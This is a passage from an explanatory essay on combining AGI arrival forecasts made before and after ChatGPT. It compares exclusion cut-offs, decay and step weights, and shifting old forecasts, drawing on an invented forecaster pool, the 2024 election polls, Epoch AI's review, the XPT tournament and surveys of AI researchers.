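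The cut-off can still affect some groups of forecasters more than others. Metaculus users kept forecasting, and AI Impacts surveyed researchers again, so newer answers replaced the ones the cut-off removed. The XPT forecasters stopped in October 2022, so dropping their answers removes the superforecasters from the pool unless someone asks a similar group again.

The people who keep making forecasts may be the ones most interested in AI. 80,000 Hours suspects that this is true of Metaculus forecasters and says that Samotsvety's members are selected for their interest in AI. Excluding older forecasts can therefore leave a pool of people who were always more likely to expect AGI soon, even if the rule is applied equally to every forecast.

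Reasons other than age are easier to apply selectively, because there are many to choose from. Cotra's forecasts of computing prices were also inaccurate, though less so than the superforecasters', and few people would drop her AGI forecast because of that. 80,000 Hours lists faults on both sides, so the charge of selectivity is weak against its review as a whole. It says that company leaders have an incentive to hype their work and have been too optimistic in the past, and that AI researchers gave answers that have already proved wrong.

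Anyone deciding whether to exclude a forecast can ask whether the superforecasters' 2022 answer would still seem too old to use if it had been 2030.

### Polls from before Biden left the 2024 race

Election forecasters had to make a similar decision when Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024 and Kamala Harris replaced him as the Democratic candidate against Donald Trump. Polls that asked voters to choose between Biden and Trump were now about a contest that wouldn't take place. Forecasters could drop them from an average of Harris's support without assuming anything about how fast opinion changes.

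ChatGPT didn't change the AGI question in this way. Someone who predicted in 2022 that AGI would arrive in 2060 was forecasting the same event as someone who answered in 2023, provided the definitions matched. Pre-ChatGPT forecasts are more like polls that asked about Harris and Trump while Biden was still running, because the wording stayed the same and only the circumstances changed.

Forecasters disagreed about whether to use those polls. The polling site 538 used only polls that began after Biden withdrew. Morris (2024) explained in *Harris and Trump are tied in 538's new polling averages* that voters might have thought differently about the contest when it was hypothetical, and estimated that Harris did about 3 points better in the newer polls.

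Silver Bulletin, election forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, set its cut-off more than three weeks earlier. It included polls that began on or after 28 June, the day after Biden's debate with Trump. Silver Bulletin argued that the debate had turned Harris's candidacy from "a weird hypothetical" into something highly plausible. Pollsters had also started asking about her regularly. In *How the election model handles a candidate swap*, Silver acknowledged that an earlier or later date could be justified, but doubted that it would make much difference with so many recent polls.

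538's stricter rule seems reasonable under the break-even formula. If individual polls vary by about 3 points and there are ten from before the withdrawal and ten from after it, the break-even bias is 1.3 points, well below the 3 points that 538 estimated. New polls also arrived quickly, and by 2 August, 12 days after Biden withdrew, 538 had enough for a national average and for averages in Georgia, Michigan and Pennsylvania. After a major AI release, the next large survey of researchers may be a year or more away.

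270toWin (2024) planned a Harris–Trump map that would use the final Biden–Trump polling figures as a stopgap in states without Harris polls. The equivalent for AGI would be to keep the superforecasters' 2022 answer, clearly labelled, until a similar group answers again. Old answers are a weaker substitute in polling than in AGI forecasting, because the old polls were about a different candidate.

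### Signs that exclusion has gone wrong

The most obvious sign of a problem is that very few forecasts remain, as when the GPT-4 cut-off left only P2 in April 2023. 538 guards against this by publishing a state's average only when it has at least five polls from at least three pollsters. A similar minimum for AGI forecasts should count separate groups as well as people, since twenty members of one forecasting team may share the same errors. Silver Bulletin took a different precaution, increasing its model's uncertainty while there were few Harris–Trump polls.

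A large pool of forecasters can also consist mainly of enthusiasts. Morris warned that excited Democrats might be more willing than Republicans to answer polls just after Harris entered the race, which would make her look more popular than she was. People impressed by a new AI model may likewise be more willing to forecast AGI.

One check is to compare the first answers of people who came back with those of people who didn't. In the invented pool, the first answers averaged 2052.5 for P2 and P3, who came back, and 2053 for P1 and P4, who didn't. These averages don't suggest that people who expected AGI sooner were more likely to return, although two people in each group can't show much. If the returning forecasters had originally averaged 2040 and the others 2060, excluding the old forecasts would mostly have removed people who had always expected AGI later.

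Exclusion can also make forecasters seem to agree more than they do. With all eight people, the invented pool runs from 2034 to 2060 and has a standard deviation of 7.9 years. After the ChatGPT cut-off, it runs from 2034 to 2044 and has a standard deviation of 4.0 years. The range narrowed without anyone becoming more certain, mainly because the cut-off removed P1, who might still say 2060 if asked.

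## Giving old forecasts less weight, or shifting them

Dropping P1 and P4 from the invented pool loses any information about AI that the other six lack. Giving them less weight or shifting them keeps them in the pool, but the two methods suit different kinds of missed news.

Sometimes the news could have moved a forecast either way. In October 2021, someone with a set of AGI forecasts from August 2020 knew that a lot had happened since, but couldn't tell, without asking the forecasters again, whether they would now give earlier or later dates. The old forecasts had become less reliable, but not predictably too early or too late, so it makes sense to rely on them less rather than shift their dates.

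In other cases, people who answered both before and after the news show which way forecasts moved and roughly how far. The old forecasts are then wrong in a known direction, and giving them less weight only reduces the error. If P1 and P4 are both 11 years too late, the pool's mean is 2.75 years too late when they have full weight and still 1.6 years too late when they have half weight. Moving both answers 11 years earlier would remove the error.

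After an unexpected jump in AI capabilities, it is usually clear which way to shift old forecasts, because many forecasters have revised theirs. How far to shift them is much less clear, so someone compiling forecasts may need to give the old ones less weight as well as shift them.

### Smooth decay or a single step

A decay weight shrinks steadily with age. If a forecast is a months old and the half-life is h months, its weight is

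(1/2)^(a/h).

Under a step weight, forecasts made after an event count in full, and all earlier ones count for the same fixed fraction, such as half. The table shows both kinds of weight for the invented pool on 1 November 2023.

| Forecaster | Latest answer | Age in months | Decay weight, six-month half-life | Step weight, half before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2060 | 17 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
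| P2 | 2043 | 7 | 0.45 | 1 |
| P3 | 2040 | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |
| P4 | 2046 | 13 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| P5 | 2042 | 10 | 0.31 | 1 |
| P6 | 2036 | 6 | 0.50 | 1 |
| P7 | 2034 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| P8 | 2044 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |

The weighted mean is the sum of each predicted year times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. It is 2040.6 with the decay weights and 2041.7 with the step weights, compared with 2043.1 with equal weights. The weighted median is 2042 with either set of weights.

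The decay weights also give less weight to people who had seen ChatGPT. P5 answered a month after its release and gets about a third of the weight of P7 or P8, who together have 45% of the total. That would make sense if a lot of relevant news had arrived during 2023, but not if ChatGPT's release was the only news that mattered.

The half-life is hard to choose. A half-life of three months would give a mean of 2039.6, one year 2041.6 and two years 2042.3. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) derives exponential decay from the assumption that events which invalidate all earlier forecasts happen independently and at a constant rate. The weight of a forecast is then the probability that no such event has happened since its author answered. At a rate of r events a year, that probability halves every 0.69/r years, so an estimate of r gives a half-life.

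A six-month half-life therefore implies about 1.4 invalidating events a year. If Metaculus forecasters had two such events in the four years from 2020 to 2023, the half-life should be nearly 17 months, which gives the pool a mean of 2042.0. AI researchers seem to have had only one between their 2016 and 2023 surveys, which would make the half-life about five years. These estimates are very rough because they rest on one or two events, but they suggest that six months is too short for AGI forecasts.

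Under the same assumption, a step weight of zero is right when the date of the last invalidating event is certain. When the date is uncertain, Hassoun and colleagues weight each forecast by the estimated probability that the event happened before it. They start from exponential decay and then look for dates when the distribution of forecasts changed. The resulting weights have several steps, which are large where a change is obvious and small where it is doubtful.

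They tested this on 650 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which stayed open for 145 days and drew 893 forecasts on average. They scored each method by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

| Weighting | Average score of the weighted median |
|---|---|
| All forecasts equal | 0.143 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.143 |
| Estimated change dates | 0.137 |

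Exponential decay did worse than ignoring age. The chosen rate halved a forecast's weight after about seven newer ones had arrived, so it relied on a very small part of the crowd. A slower rate might have done better, although Hassoun and colleagues describe theirs as close to the best. Estimating change dates helped slightly, and they report that it helped even less on questions that ask for a number or a date.

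The comparison also favoured recent forecasts because the data didn't identify the forecasters. Equal weighting therefore counted every answer a person had given, including those they had since replaced. The invented pool already excludes replaced answers.

Other forecasting research supports some preference for recent forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared prediction markets with polls of forecasters and found that market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. Polls of forecasters working in teams beat the markets after the researchers gave older forecasts less weight, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. Because they made all three changes together, the comparison doesn't show how much favoring recent forecasts contributed.

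In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) used a similar recipe on 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The "decay" term in his formula gives full weight to the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question and no weight to the rest. His aggregate was the most accurate of the methods he compared, though he didn't test it without this cut-off. In the invented pool, 72% of eight people is about six, so this rule would drop P1 and P4, as a ChatGPT cut-off does.

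Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions settled within weeks or months, where recent forecasts benefit from being made close to the outcome. *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) discusses how to balance using recent forecasts against keeping the crowd large enough. The balance should favour a larger crowd more for AGI than for next month's election.

Weighting also can't help when the pool has no newer forecasts to favour. On 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, four people in the pool had answered, all before the release. Their mean was 2052.8, and halving all four weights doesn't change it. Exponential decay has a related limitation, because the ratio between two forecasts' weights stays the same as they age. If nobody in the pool answered after November 2023, the decayed mean would still be 2040.6 in 2030. The forecasts would be much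 less reliable by then, and the compiler would have to report a wider range around the mean to show that.

A platform may already give recent forecasts more weight. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, its community prediction starts from a median weighted this way. Discounting that median by the average age of its forecasts would partly repeat the correction.

### A hundred old forecasts can share one error

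Giving an old forecast half the weight of a new one can have a statistical basis. Suppose that forecasts made on the same day have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 years, and that news since the old forecasts could have moved them earlier or later, also with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 100 for a new forecast and 100 + 100 = 200 for an old one. The standard way to combine unbiased estimates with independent errors is to weight each by one divided by its variance, so an old forecast should count half as much as a new one.

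It is tempting to apply the same weight to every old forecast in a pool. With 100 old forecasts and 5 new ones, the totals would be:

- old forecasts: 100 × 1/200 = 0.5
- new forecasts: 5 × 1/100 = 0.05

The old group would have 0.5 / 0.55 = 91% of the weight.

This is far too much, because the 100 forecasters all missed the same news. Averaging their answers cancels their individual errors but leaves the error they share. The variance of the old group's mean is

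100/100 + 100 = 101,

where the first term is the individual variance divided by the number of forecasters and the second is the missed news, which isn't divided by anything. The new group's mean has a variance of 100/5 = 20. Weighting the two group means instead of the 105 individuals gives:

- old group: 1/101 = 0.0099
- new group: 1/20 = 0.05

The old group now has 0.0099 / 0.0599, or about 17%, of the weight.

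The 91% weighting has a typical error of 9.1 years, compared with 4.1 years for the 17% weighting. Using only the five new forecasts gives a typical error of 4.5 years, so a compiler who weights each forecast separately would do better to discard all 100 old ones.

More old forecasts would hardly help. A single one would deserve 9% of the weight, ten together would deserve 15%, and even a million no more than a sixth. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) studies the same kind of limit in surveys of professional economists, where each additional respondent improves the average by less.

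The new forecasters can share an error too. If the same excitement gave all five a shared error with a standard deviation of 5 years, the variance of their mean would rise from 20 to 45. The old group should then get 31% of the weight, provided its own shared error is unrelated to the new group's.

In the invented pool, the old group is just P1 and P4. Weighting by group gives them 10% of the total weight together, compared with 14% when each gets half weight. The mean moves from 2041.7 to 2041.2, so grouping matters much less when there are few old forecasts.

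### The trust weights in Epoch's review

In its 2023 literature review, Epoch AI weighted whole sources instead of individual forecasters. For judgement-based forecasts, it asked eight of its staff how likely the forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this problem. For forecasts from explicit models, it asked them how likely the model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. It scaled each person's answers to add up to one, then averaged them across the eight. The table shows the weights for the judgement-based forecasts, in order of information date.

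| Forecast | Information date | Average weight | Range among the eight staff | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2021 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey | Summer 2022 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 40% |
| Cotra | August 2022 | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 11 October 2022 | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 | 63% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 60% |

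Epoch gave the AI Impacts survey of 738 researchers a fifth of the weight it gave Samotsvety's eight forecasters. If Epoch had weighted forecasts by the number of people behind them, the survey would have far outweighed everything else.

Apart from Karnofsky's, more recent forecasts got more weight. The staff may not have been discounting for age, since neither question mentioned it and Epoch AI's comments on the answers give other reasons. Most of the staff knew Samotsvety and Metaculus well and trusted their forecasting. They disagreed more about the survey of researchers, partly because of its method, and those who liked Cotra's earlier model tended to give more weight to her personal forecast.

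How Epoch AI treated Samotsvety also suggests that age wasn't the reason. Epoch AI first published the review with Samotsvety's older forecast, and later replaced it with the January 2023 numbers rather than averaging the two. The staff presumably chose their weights before this update, in which case they can't have favoured Samotsvety for answering after ChatGPT.

Epoch AI's staff gave a weight of only 0.03 to a model-based forecast of when computers would be able to simulate a whole human brain, partly for a reason related to its age. The model relied on projections of computing power that had since turned out wrong. A specific failed prediction like this is a better reason for distrust than the number of years since publication.

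Giving the older forecasts less weight would have made little difference. Epoch AI converted each probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and took a weighted geometric mean, which gave a 57% chance of AGI by 2050. Halving the weights of the four sources from before ChatGPT would raise it to 58%. Weighting all five sources equally would give 53%, so the staff's trust in particular forecasters affected the result more than a discount for age would have.

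According to the review, Grace and colleagues also misdate the 2039 median on Metaculus's strong AGI question. They give 2023, but Epoch AI, their source, took the reading on 11 October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. So there is no known reading of the question between 31 October 2022 and GPT-4's release. The median's fall from 2040 to about 2033 could therefore have followed either release, and the case for attributing the fall to GPT-4 is weaker than the 2023 date suggests.

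### Shifting P1 and P4

P2 moved from 2055 to 2043 and P3 from 2050 to 2040, an average of 11 years earlier. The simplest way to shift P1's and P4's answers is to subtract 11 years from each.

The alternative is to scale the time remaining. On 1 August 2022, P2 expected AGI in 32.4 years, and on 1 April 2023 in 19.75 years, which is 0.61 times as long. P3's estimate fell from 27.25 years to 16.6, also 0.61 times as long. Applying this ratio to P1's June 2022 estimate of 37.6 years gives 22.9 years. Counted from 1 May 2023, halfway between the two revisions, that puts AGI in about 2046. The same calculation reduces P4's 23.25 years to 14.2, which puts AGI in mid-2037.

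| Treatment | P1 | P4 | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2060 | 2046 | 2043.1 |
| Subtract 11 years | 2049 | 2035 | 2040.4 |
| Multiply the remaining time by 0.61 | About 2046 | 2037.5 | 2040.3 |

The pool's mean is nearly the same with either method, because scaling puts P1 about three years earlier than subtraction does and P4 about two and a half years later. But the gap between P1 and P4 stays at 14 years with subtraction and narrows to less than nine with scaling.

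Subtraction can also produce impossible dates. It would move a forecast of 2030, made in October 2022, to 2019, before the forecast was made. Scaling would move it to 2027. For a forecast of 2200, subtraction would give 2189, but scaling would give 2131, a change of almost 70 years that nobody observed.

Scaling the time remaining fits the surveys of AI researchers better than subtracting a fixed number of years. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date moved by far more years than the HLMI date, but the time remaining fell by about a third for both (from 142 years to 93 for FAOL). The respondents weren't necessarily the same people, but the pattern suggests that forecasters with distant dates move them by more years than forecasters with near ones. Scaling is therefore the better default when a pool contains both.

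Shifting also keeps more of the disagreement than exclusion does. The eight shifted answers have a standard deviation of 5.2 years, compared with 4.0 for the six that remain after a ChatGPT cut-off. P1's answer is still the latest, which is reasonable because P1 originally expected AGI later than everyone else.

### People who revise and people who don't

Shifting the forecasts of P1 and P4 assumes that they would have changed their minds as much as P2 and P3 did. But people may return to a question because their view has changed. On a platform, someone whose forecast was still 2060 after seeing ChatGPT had no reason to enter it again. In that case, the average revision would overstate how much the forecasters who didn't return had changed their minds.

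If P1 and P4 would have moved their forecasts only half as far, by 5.5 years, the pool's mean would be 2041.8 instead of 2040.4. If they wouldn't have moved them at all, the mean would stay at 2043.1. Each year of error in the shift changes the mean by a quarter of a year, because the shift applies to two of the eight people. If most of the forecasts in a pool were old, the mean would be off by nearly the whole error.

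A survey that invites everyone back has less of this problem than a platform that waits for people to return. Even so, most of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted again in 2019 did not reply. Comparing people who answered straight away with those who needed several reminders is a partial check. If the slower group changed their forecast dates much less, those who never replied probably changed theirs less too.

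Repeat respondents may also have changed their minds for reasons that don't apply to other forecasters. Epoch AI attributes much of the change between Samotsvety's two estimates to the group's move from base rates to reasoning about AI progress itself. If a forecaster already reasoned from the details of AI progress in 2022, shifting their forecast by Samotsvety's full change would adjust for a move they had already made.

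### Counting the same news twice

If P4 had foreseen something like ChatGPT, the original answer of 2046 already accounted for some of the news, and subtracting 11 years would count that part twice. The resulting forecast, 2035, would be earlier than everyone else's in the pool except P7's.

The period a revision covers can cause the same error. P2 and P3 first answered before ChatGPT and revised after GPT-4, so their 11-year shift reflects both releases. P5 answered in January 2023 and had already seen ChatGPT. A compiler who treated GPT-4 as the shock and also moved P5 by 11 years would count the effect of ChatGPT twice for P5 and get a mean of 2039.0 instead of 2040.4. The shift for P5 should come from people who first answered around January 2023 and again after GPT-4, but this pool has none.

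Shifting also gives the people who revised their forecasts more influence than a pool of eight answers suggests. If P2's new answer had been one year earlier, the unshifted mean would fall by an eighth of a year. With subtraction, it would fall by a quarter of a year, because P1's and P4's answers would also move earlier. If P2 and P3 overreacted to GPT-4, shifting carries that overreaction into P1's and P4's forecasts, which might otherwise have offset it.

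Applying a full discount for age on top of a shift would also count the missed news twice. After a shift, the discount should reflect only the remaining uncertainty about the shift's size. In the example of 100 old and 5 new forecasts, suppose data from repeat respondents give an estimate of the missed news's effect with a standard deviation of 4 years. The variance of the old group's mean then falls from 101 to 1 + 16 = 17, slightly below the new group's 20, and the old group's weight rises from 17% to 54%. Good data from repeat respondents can therefore make a large set of old forecasts valuable again, as long as the error in the shift is unrelated to the new forecasters' errors.

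### Estimating what forecasters would say between surveys

Economists have tried to update old forecasts without waiting for the next survey. *Forecasting Professional Forecasters* (Ghysels and Wright, working paper 2006, journal article 2009) used daily prices from financial markets to do this. Professional forecasters and investors react to much of the same economic news, but prices change every day while the surveys come out monthly or quarterly. Price changes since the last survey should therefore help predict how the next one will differ.

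Ghysels and Wright used 62 rounds of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey, from 1990 to 2005. They took the median forecasts of economic growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate, each for one to four quarters ahead. They also used 165 rounds of Consensus Forecasts, a monthly survey. Their market data were daily stock returns and daily changes in several interest rates.

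They estimated the missing forecasts in two ways:

- A regression predicted the next survey's median from the previous median and a weighted sum of the daily price changes. Two months of trading would normally require about 44 separate coefficients, far too many for 62 surveys, so they made the daily weights follow a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers.
- A Kalman filter, a method for tracking something that one can observe only occasionally or with noise, treated the forecasters' views as changing every day but visible only at each survey deadline. It used the daily price changes as noisy clues to the path in between.

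The benchmark forecast was that the next survey would repeat the last one, which is what a compiler assumes when leaving an old forecast unadjusted. Ghysels and Wright estimated their models on earlier surveys and tested them on those from 1998 onwards. With three-month and ten-year Treasury yields as the market data, the regression's typical error was on average about 22% lower than the benchmark's across the four variables and four horizons.

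The method's results varied a lot with the data and were best for unemployment and Treasury bill rates. When the regression used stock returns instead of interest rates, its results for inflation were 8% to 16% worse than the benchmark, so the adjustment made the old forecasts a less accurate guide to the new ones. The improvements for Consensus Forecasts were smaller, perhaps because a monthly survey has less time to become stale.

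The Kalman filter was generally worse than the regression at predicting the next survey, but it could estimate the effect of a single piece of news. Ghysels and Wright looked at 182 monthly reports on US employment. When a report showed 100,000 more jobs than expected, forecasts of growth one quarter ahead rose by an estimated 0.06 percentage points, and those for four quarters ahead by 0.01. A similar estimate for AI would show how far a given release had moved AGI forecasts, separately from other events that season.

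The method has limits even in economics. It estimates the median forecast, not what a particular forecaster would now think. Ghysels and Wright knew only the survey deadlines, not when people formed their views. Models that allowed for a delay generally predicted better, which suggests that many of the answers were somewhat old when the survey closed. A good estimate of what forecasters would say also isn't necessarily a good forecast of the economy. Ghysels and Wright's estimates were more accurate than a simple "no change" forecast for growth and inflation, but not for interest rates.

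For AGI forecasts, the larger obstacle is the lack of data. There are only three ESPAI waves, instead of 62, and no market price closely tracks when AGI is expected to arrive. The Metaculus median is the most obvious daily substitute, but it would have misled anyone who used it to update the survey of AI researchers in 2022. The median fell that spring, and the researchers' HLMI date barely reflected the fall.

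Their test is easy to copy, though. A compiler with repeat respondents can hide one person's second answer, predict it from how the others' answers changed, and compare the error with that of the unadjusted first answer. P3's answer moved ten years earlier, and shifting P2's old answer of 2055 by the same amount gives 2045. That is two years from P2's real second answer of 2043, while the old answer was 12 years off. The test was bound to look good here because it used only two people, whose answers moved by similar amounts. With a few dozen real respondents, including some whose forecasts had moved later, it would show whether shifting old forecasts is better than leaving them alone.

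## Keeping old forecasts as a record of earlier views

Someone who drops P1's forecast of 2060 from the aggregate should still keep it on file with its date, because it is the only evidence of what P1 expected before ChatGPT. Anyone can also check any other predictions P1 made whose outcomes are now known. Guessing later what P1 thought in 2022 is a poor substitute, because it is hard to reconstruct an expectation once the outcome is known.

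### How the XPT forecasters did

The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, left an unusually full record of views from just before ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and later with the other group. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the XPT.

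The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it offered accuracy prizes only on questions about 2024 and 2030. For longer-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly guessing what other people will guess, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. It also rewarded arguments that persuaded others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. Not having heard the experts' arguments therefore can't explain the superforecasters' late dates for AGI.

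Besides the date of "advanced AI", the tournament asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Group | People answering | AGI affirmed by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Year for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 34 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 12 to 24 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
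| AI experts only | 5 to 9 | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

The earliest of these forecasts is for 2030. The AI experts' 9% will look much better than the superforecasters' 1% if the event has happened by then, and slightly worse if it hasn't, but only five AI experts answered that question.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored them. Four concerned AI performance. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities that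 each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters were further off. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to be $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

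Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a bigger gain than choosing the better group would have given.

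### Scoring the 2016 survey of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 ESPAI, noted that many of the survey's milestones were forecast to be reached within a decade and would show how reliable individual experts were. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made an early attempt to check the forecasts in February 2023, using the median answers for 32 narrow tasks.

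It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The respondents had estimated the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Rethink Priorities used these estimates to work out each task's probability five and a half years after the survey, then judged from public results whether AI had done the task. It counted ten successes, compared with about nine implied by the respondents' answers. The forecasts scored 0.19, which Rethink Priorities corrected to 0.21 after it changed its verdict on two tasks in response to readers' comments. The tasks were playing StarCraft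 and explaining moves in a computer game.

The respondents' score would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. They therefore had the overall pace about right, but it is less clear that they knew which tasks would come first. Giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. When Rethink Priorities randomly reassigned the forecasts to different tasks, the score rose to 0.31, but it did this only once, and the average over many random reassignments would be about 0.27.

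The method was also unfavorable to the respondents. If they gave a task a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten, Rethink Priorities counted their forecast for five and a half years as 10%, although they would presumably have given a higher figure.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the same survey and was impressed. He found that six tasks had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. He then graded the 2022 wave, which repeated the questions with mostly new respondents, and found that nine tasks had come earlier than the new median dates and none later.

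Some of the 2022 forecasts gave future dates for things that AI appeared to have done already. In 2016, respondents expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019. A program called Pluribus beat top professionals that year, and Alexander's three judges accepted that as meeting the milestone, but the 2022 respondents gave a date of 2027. They also moved the date for sorting unfamiliar objects into classes from about 2020 to 2025, although Alexander dates that achievement to 2021.

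Respondents might have misread the question because they assumed a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened. Alexander checked this by looking at five tasks that his judges thought ChatGPT was the first to achieve, a few months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those tasks to take four to ten years, similar to their forecasts for other hard tasks.

His explanation is that many people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "about six years", whatever the year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. If he is right, the 2016 respondents did well partly because AI happened to reach the tasks in about the number of years they had named. Nobody could have noticed this pattern from the 2022 answers alone.

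### How surprising a result was

Old forecasts also help people decide how much a new result should change their views. A large jump in a score is no reason for them to revise their views if they already expected it. For example, Epoch AI reports that 421 people forecast the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The starting score was 2%, or 24% after results for OpenAI's o3 model came out. The median forecast was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%.

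Progress on the MATH benchmark is the standard historical example of an unexpected jump. In 2021, when the best models solved about 7% of its problems, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created it, commissioned forecasts through the platform Hypermind. The forecasters expected 52% after several years, which seemed so high to Steinhardt that he doubted whether his own range included 50%. By mid-2022 a Google model had scored 50.3%. One forecaster quoted in *AI forecasting one year in* thought the result would very likely have been above their 95th percentile even if Hypermind's interface had allowed wider ranges. People forecasting AGI in summer 2022 had good reason to take notice of the result, but any current forecast should already take it into account, so today it is only evidence about forecasters at the time.

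A more recent example is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts and superforecasters, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

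The five-year forecast had come true within weeks, but a reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models had previously solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI systems. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the experts were wrong by about three, which is a real miss but a much smaller one than the percentages alone would suggest.

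Comparing a forecast with its outcome is a better measure of surprise than the size of people's revisions. Kokotajlo, whom Alexander quotes, returned to the Metaculus AGI question in April and May 2022 after about two years away. He said he moved his date earlier mostly because he sat down and thought the question through again, which dramatic releases often prompt people to do. Much of his revision reflected two years of other thinking, although it would look like a reaction to that spring's releases.

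A surprising benchmark score also shouldn't change everyone's AGI date equally. Epoch AI notes that some people expect scores to rise quickly but AGI to arrive late, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI. Even a score that astonishes them may give them little reason to change their date.

### Who saw it coming

Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking how well different kinds of forecaster do on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, and using the results to weight their longer-range forecasts. In the XPT, for example, the AI experts gave the MATH outcome a 21.4% chance and the superforecasters 9.3%, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now give the experts about 70% of the weight.

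The four AI questions together provide more evidence than one question, but much less than four independent ones, because a group that underestimated language models in general would have missed all four for the same reason. Calculating the ratio for each question and multiplying them gives the experts odds of about 65 to 1, which would be right only if the four results were independent.

Luck is an even bigger problem when judging individuals. If 100 people guess at random on four yes-or-no questions, about six will get all four right and look skilled in hindsight. A sound test is to identify the promising forecasters first and then check them on new questions.

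Steinhardt's forecasts show that a short record can mislead. In 2021 he expected less progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he was less accurate. He registered new forecasts in July 2022 and did well, with the outcomes a year later falling at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* compares him with Hypermind, Metaculus and the XPT participants. According to Sarma and colleagues, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while the Hypermind superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Anyone choosing between Steinhardt and Hypermind on the first year's results would have picked Hypermind, which then did worse.

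There is little evidence that people who forecast near-term events well also forecast AGI well. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks. One reason may be that people who disagree about those risks usually give similar answers to near-term questions. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

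It is also uncertain whom the XPT experts represent. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another comment quotes the report as saying that about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts' better results on AI benchmarks are a reason to listen to similar people about next year's benchmarks, but a weaker reason to trust a survey of machine-learning researchers about 2047.

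### When revisions keep going the same way

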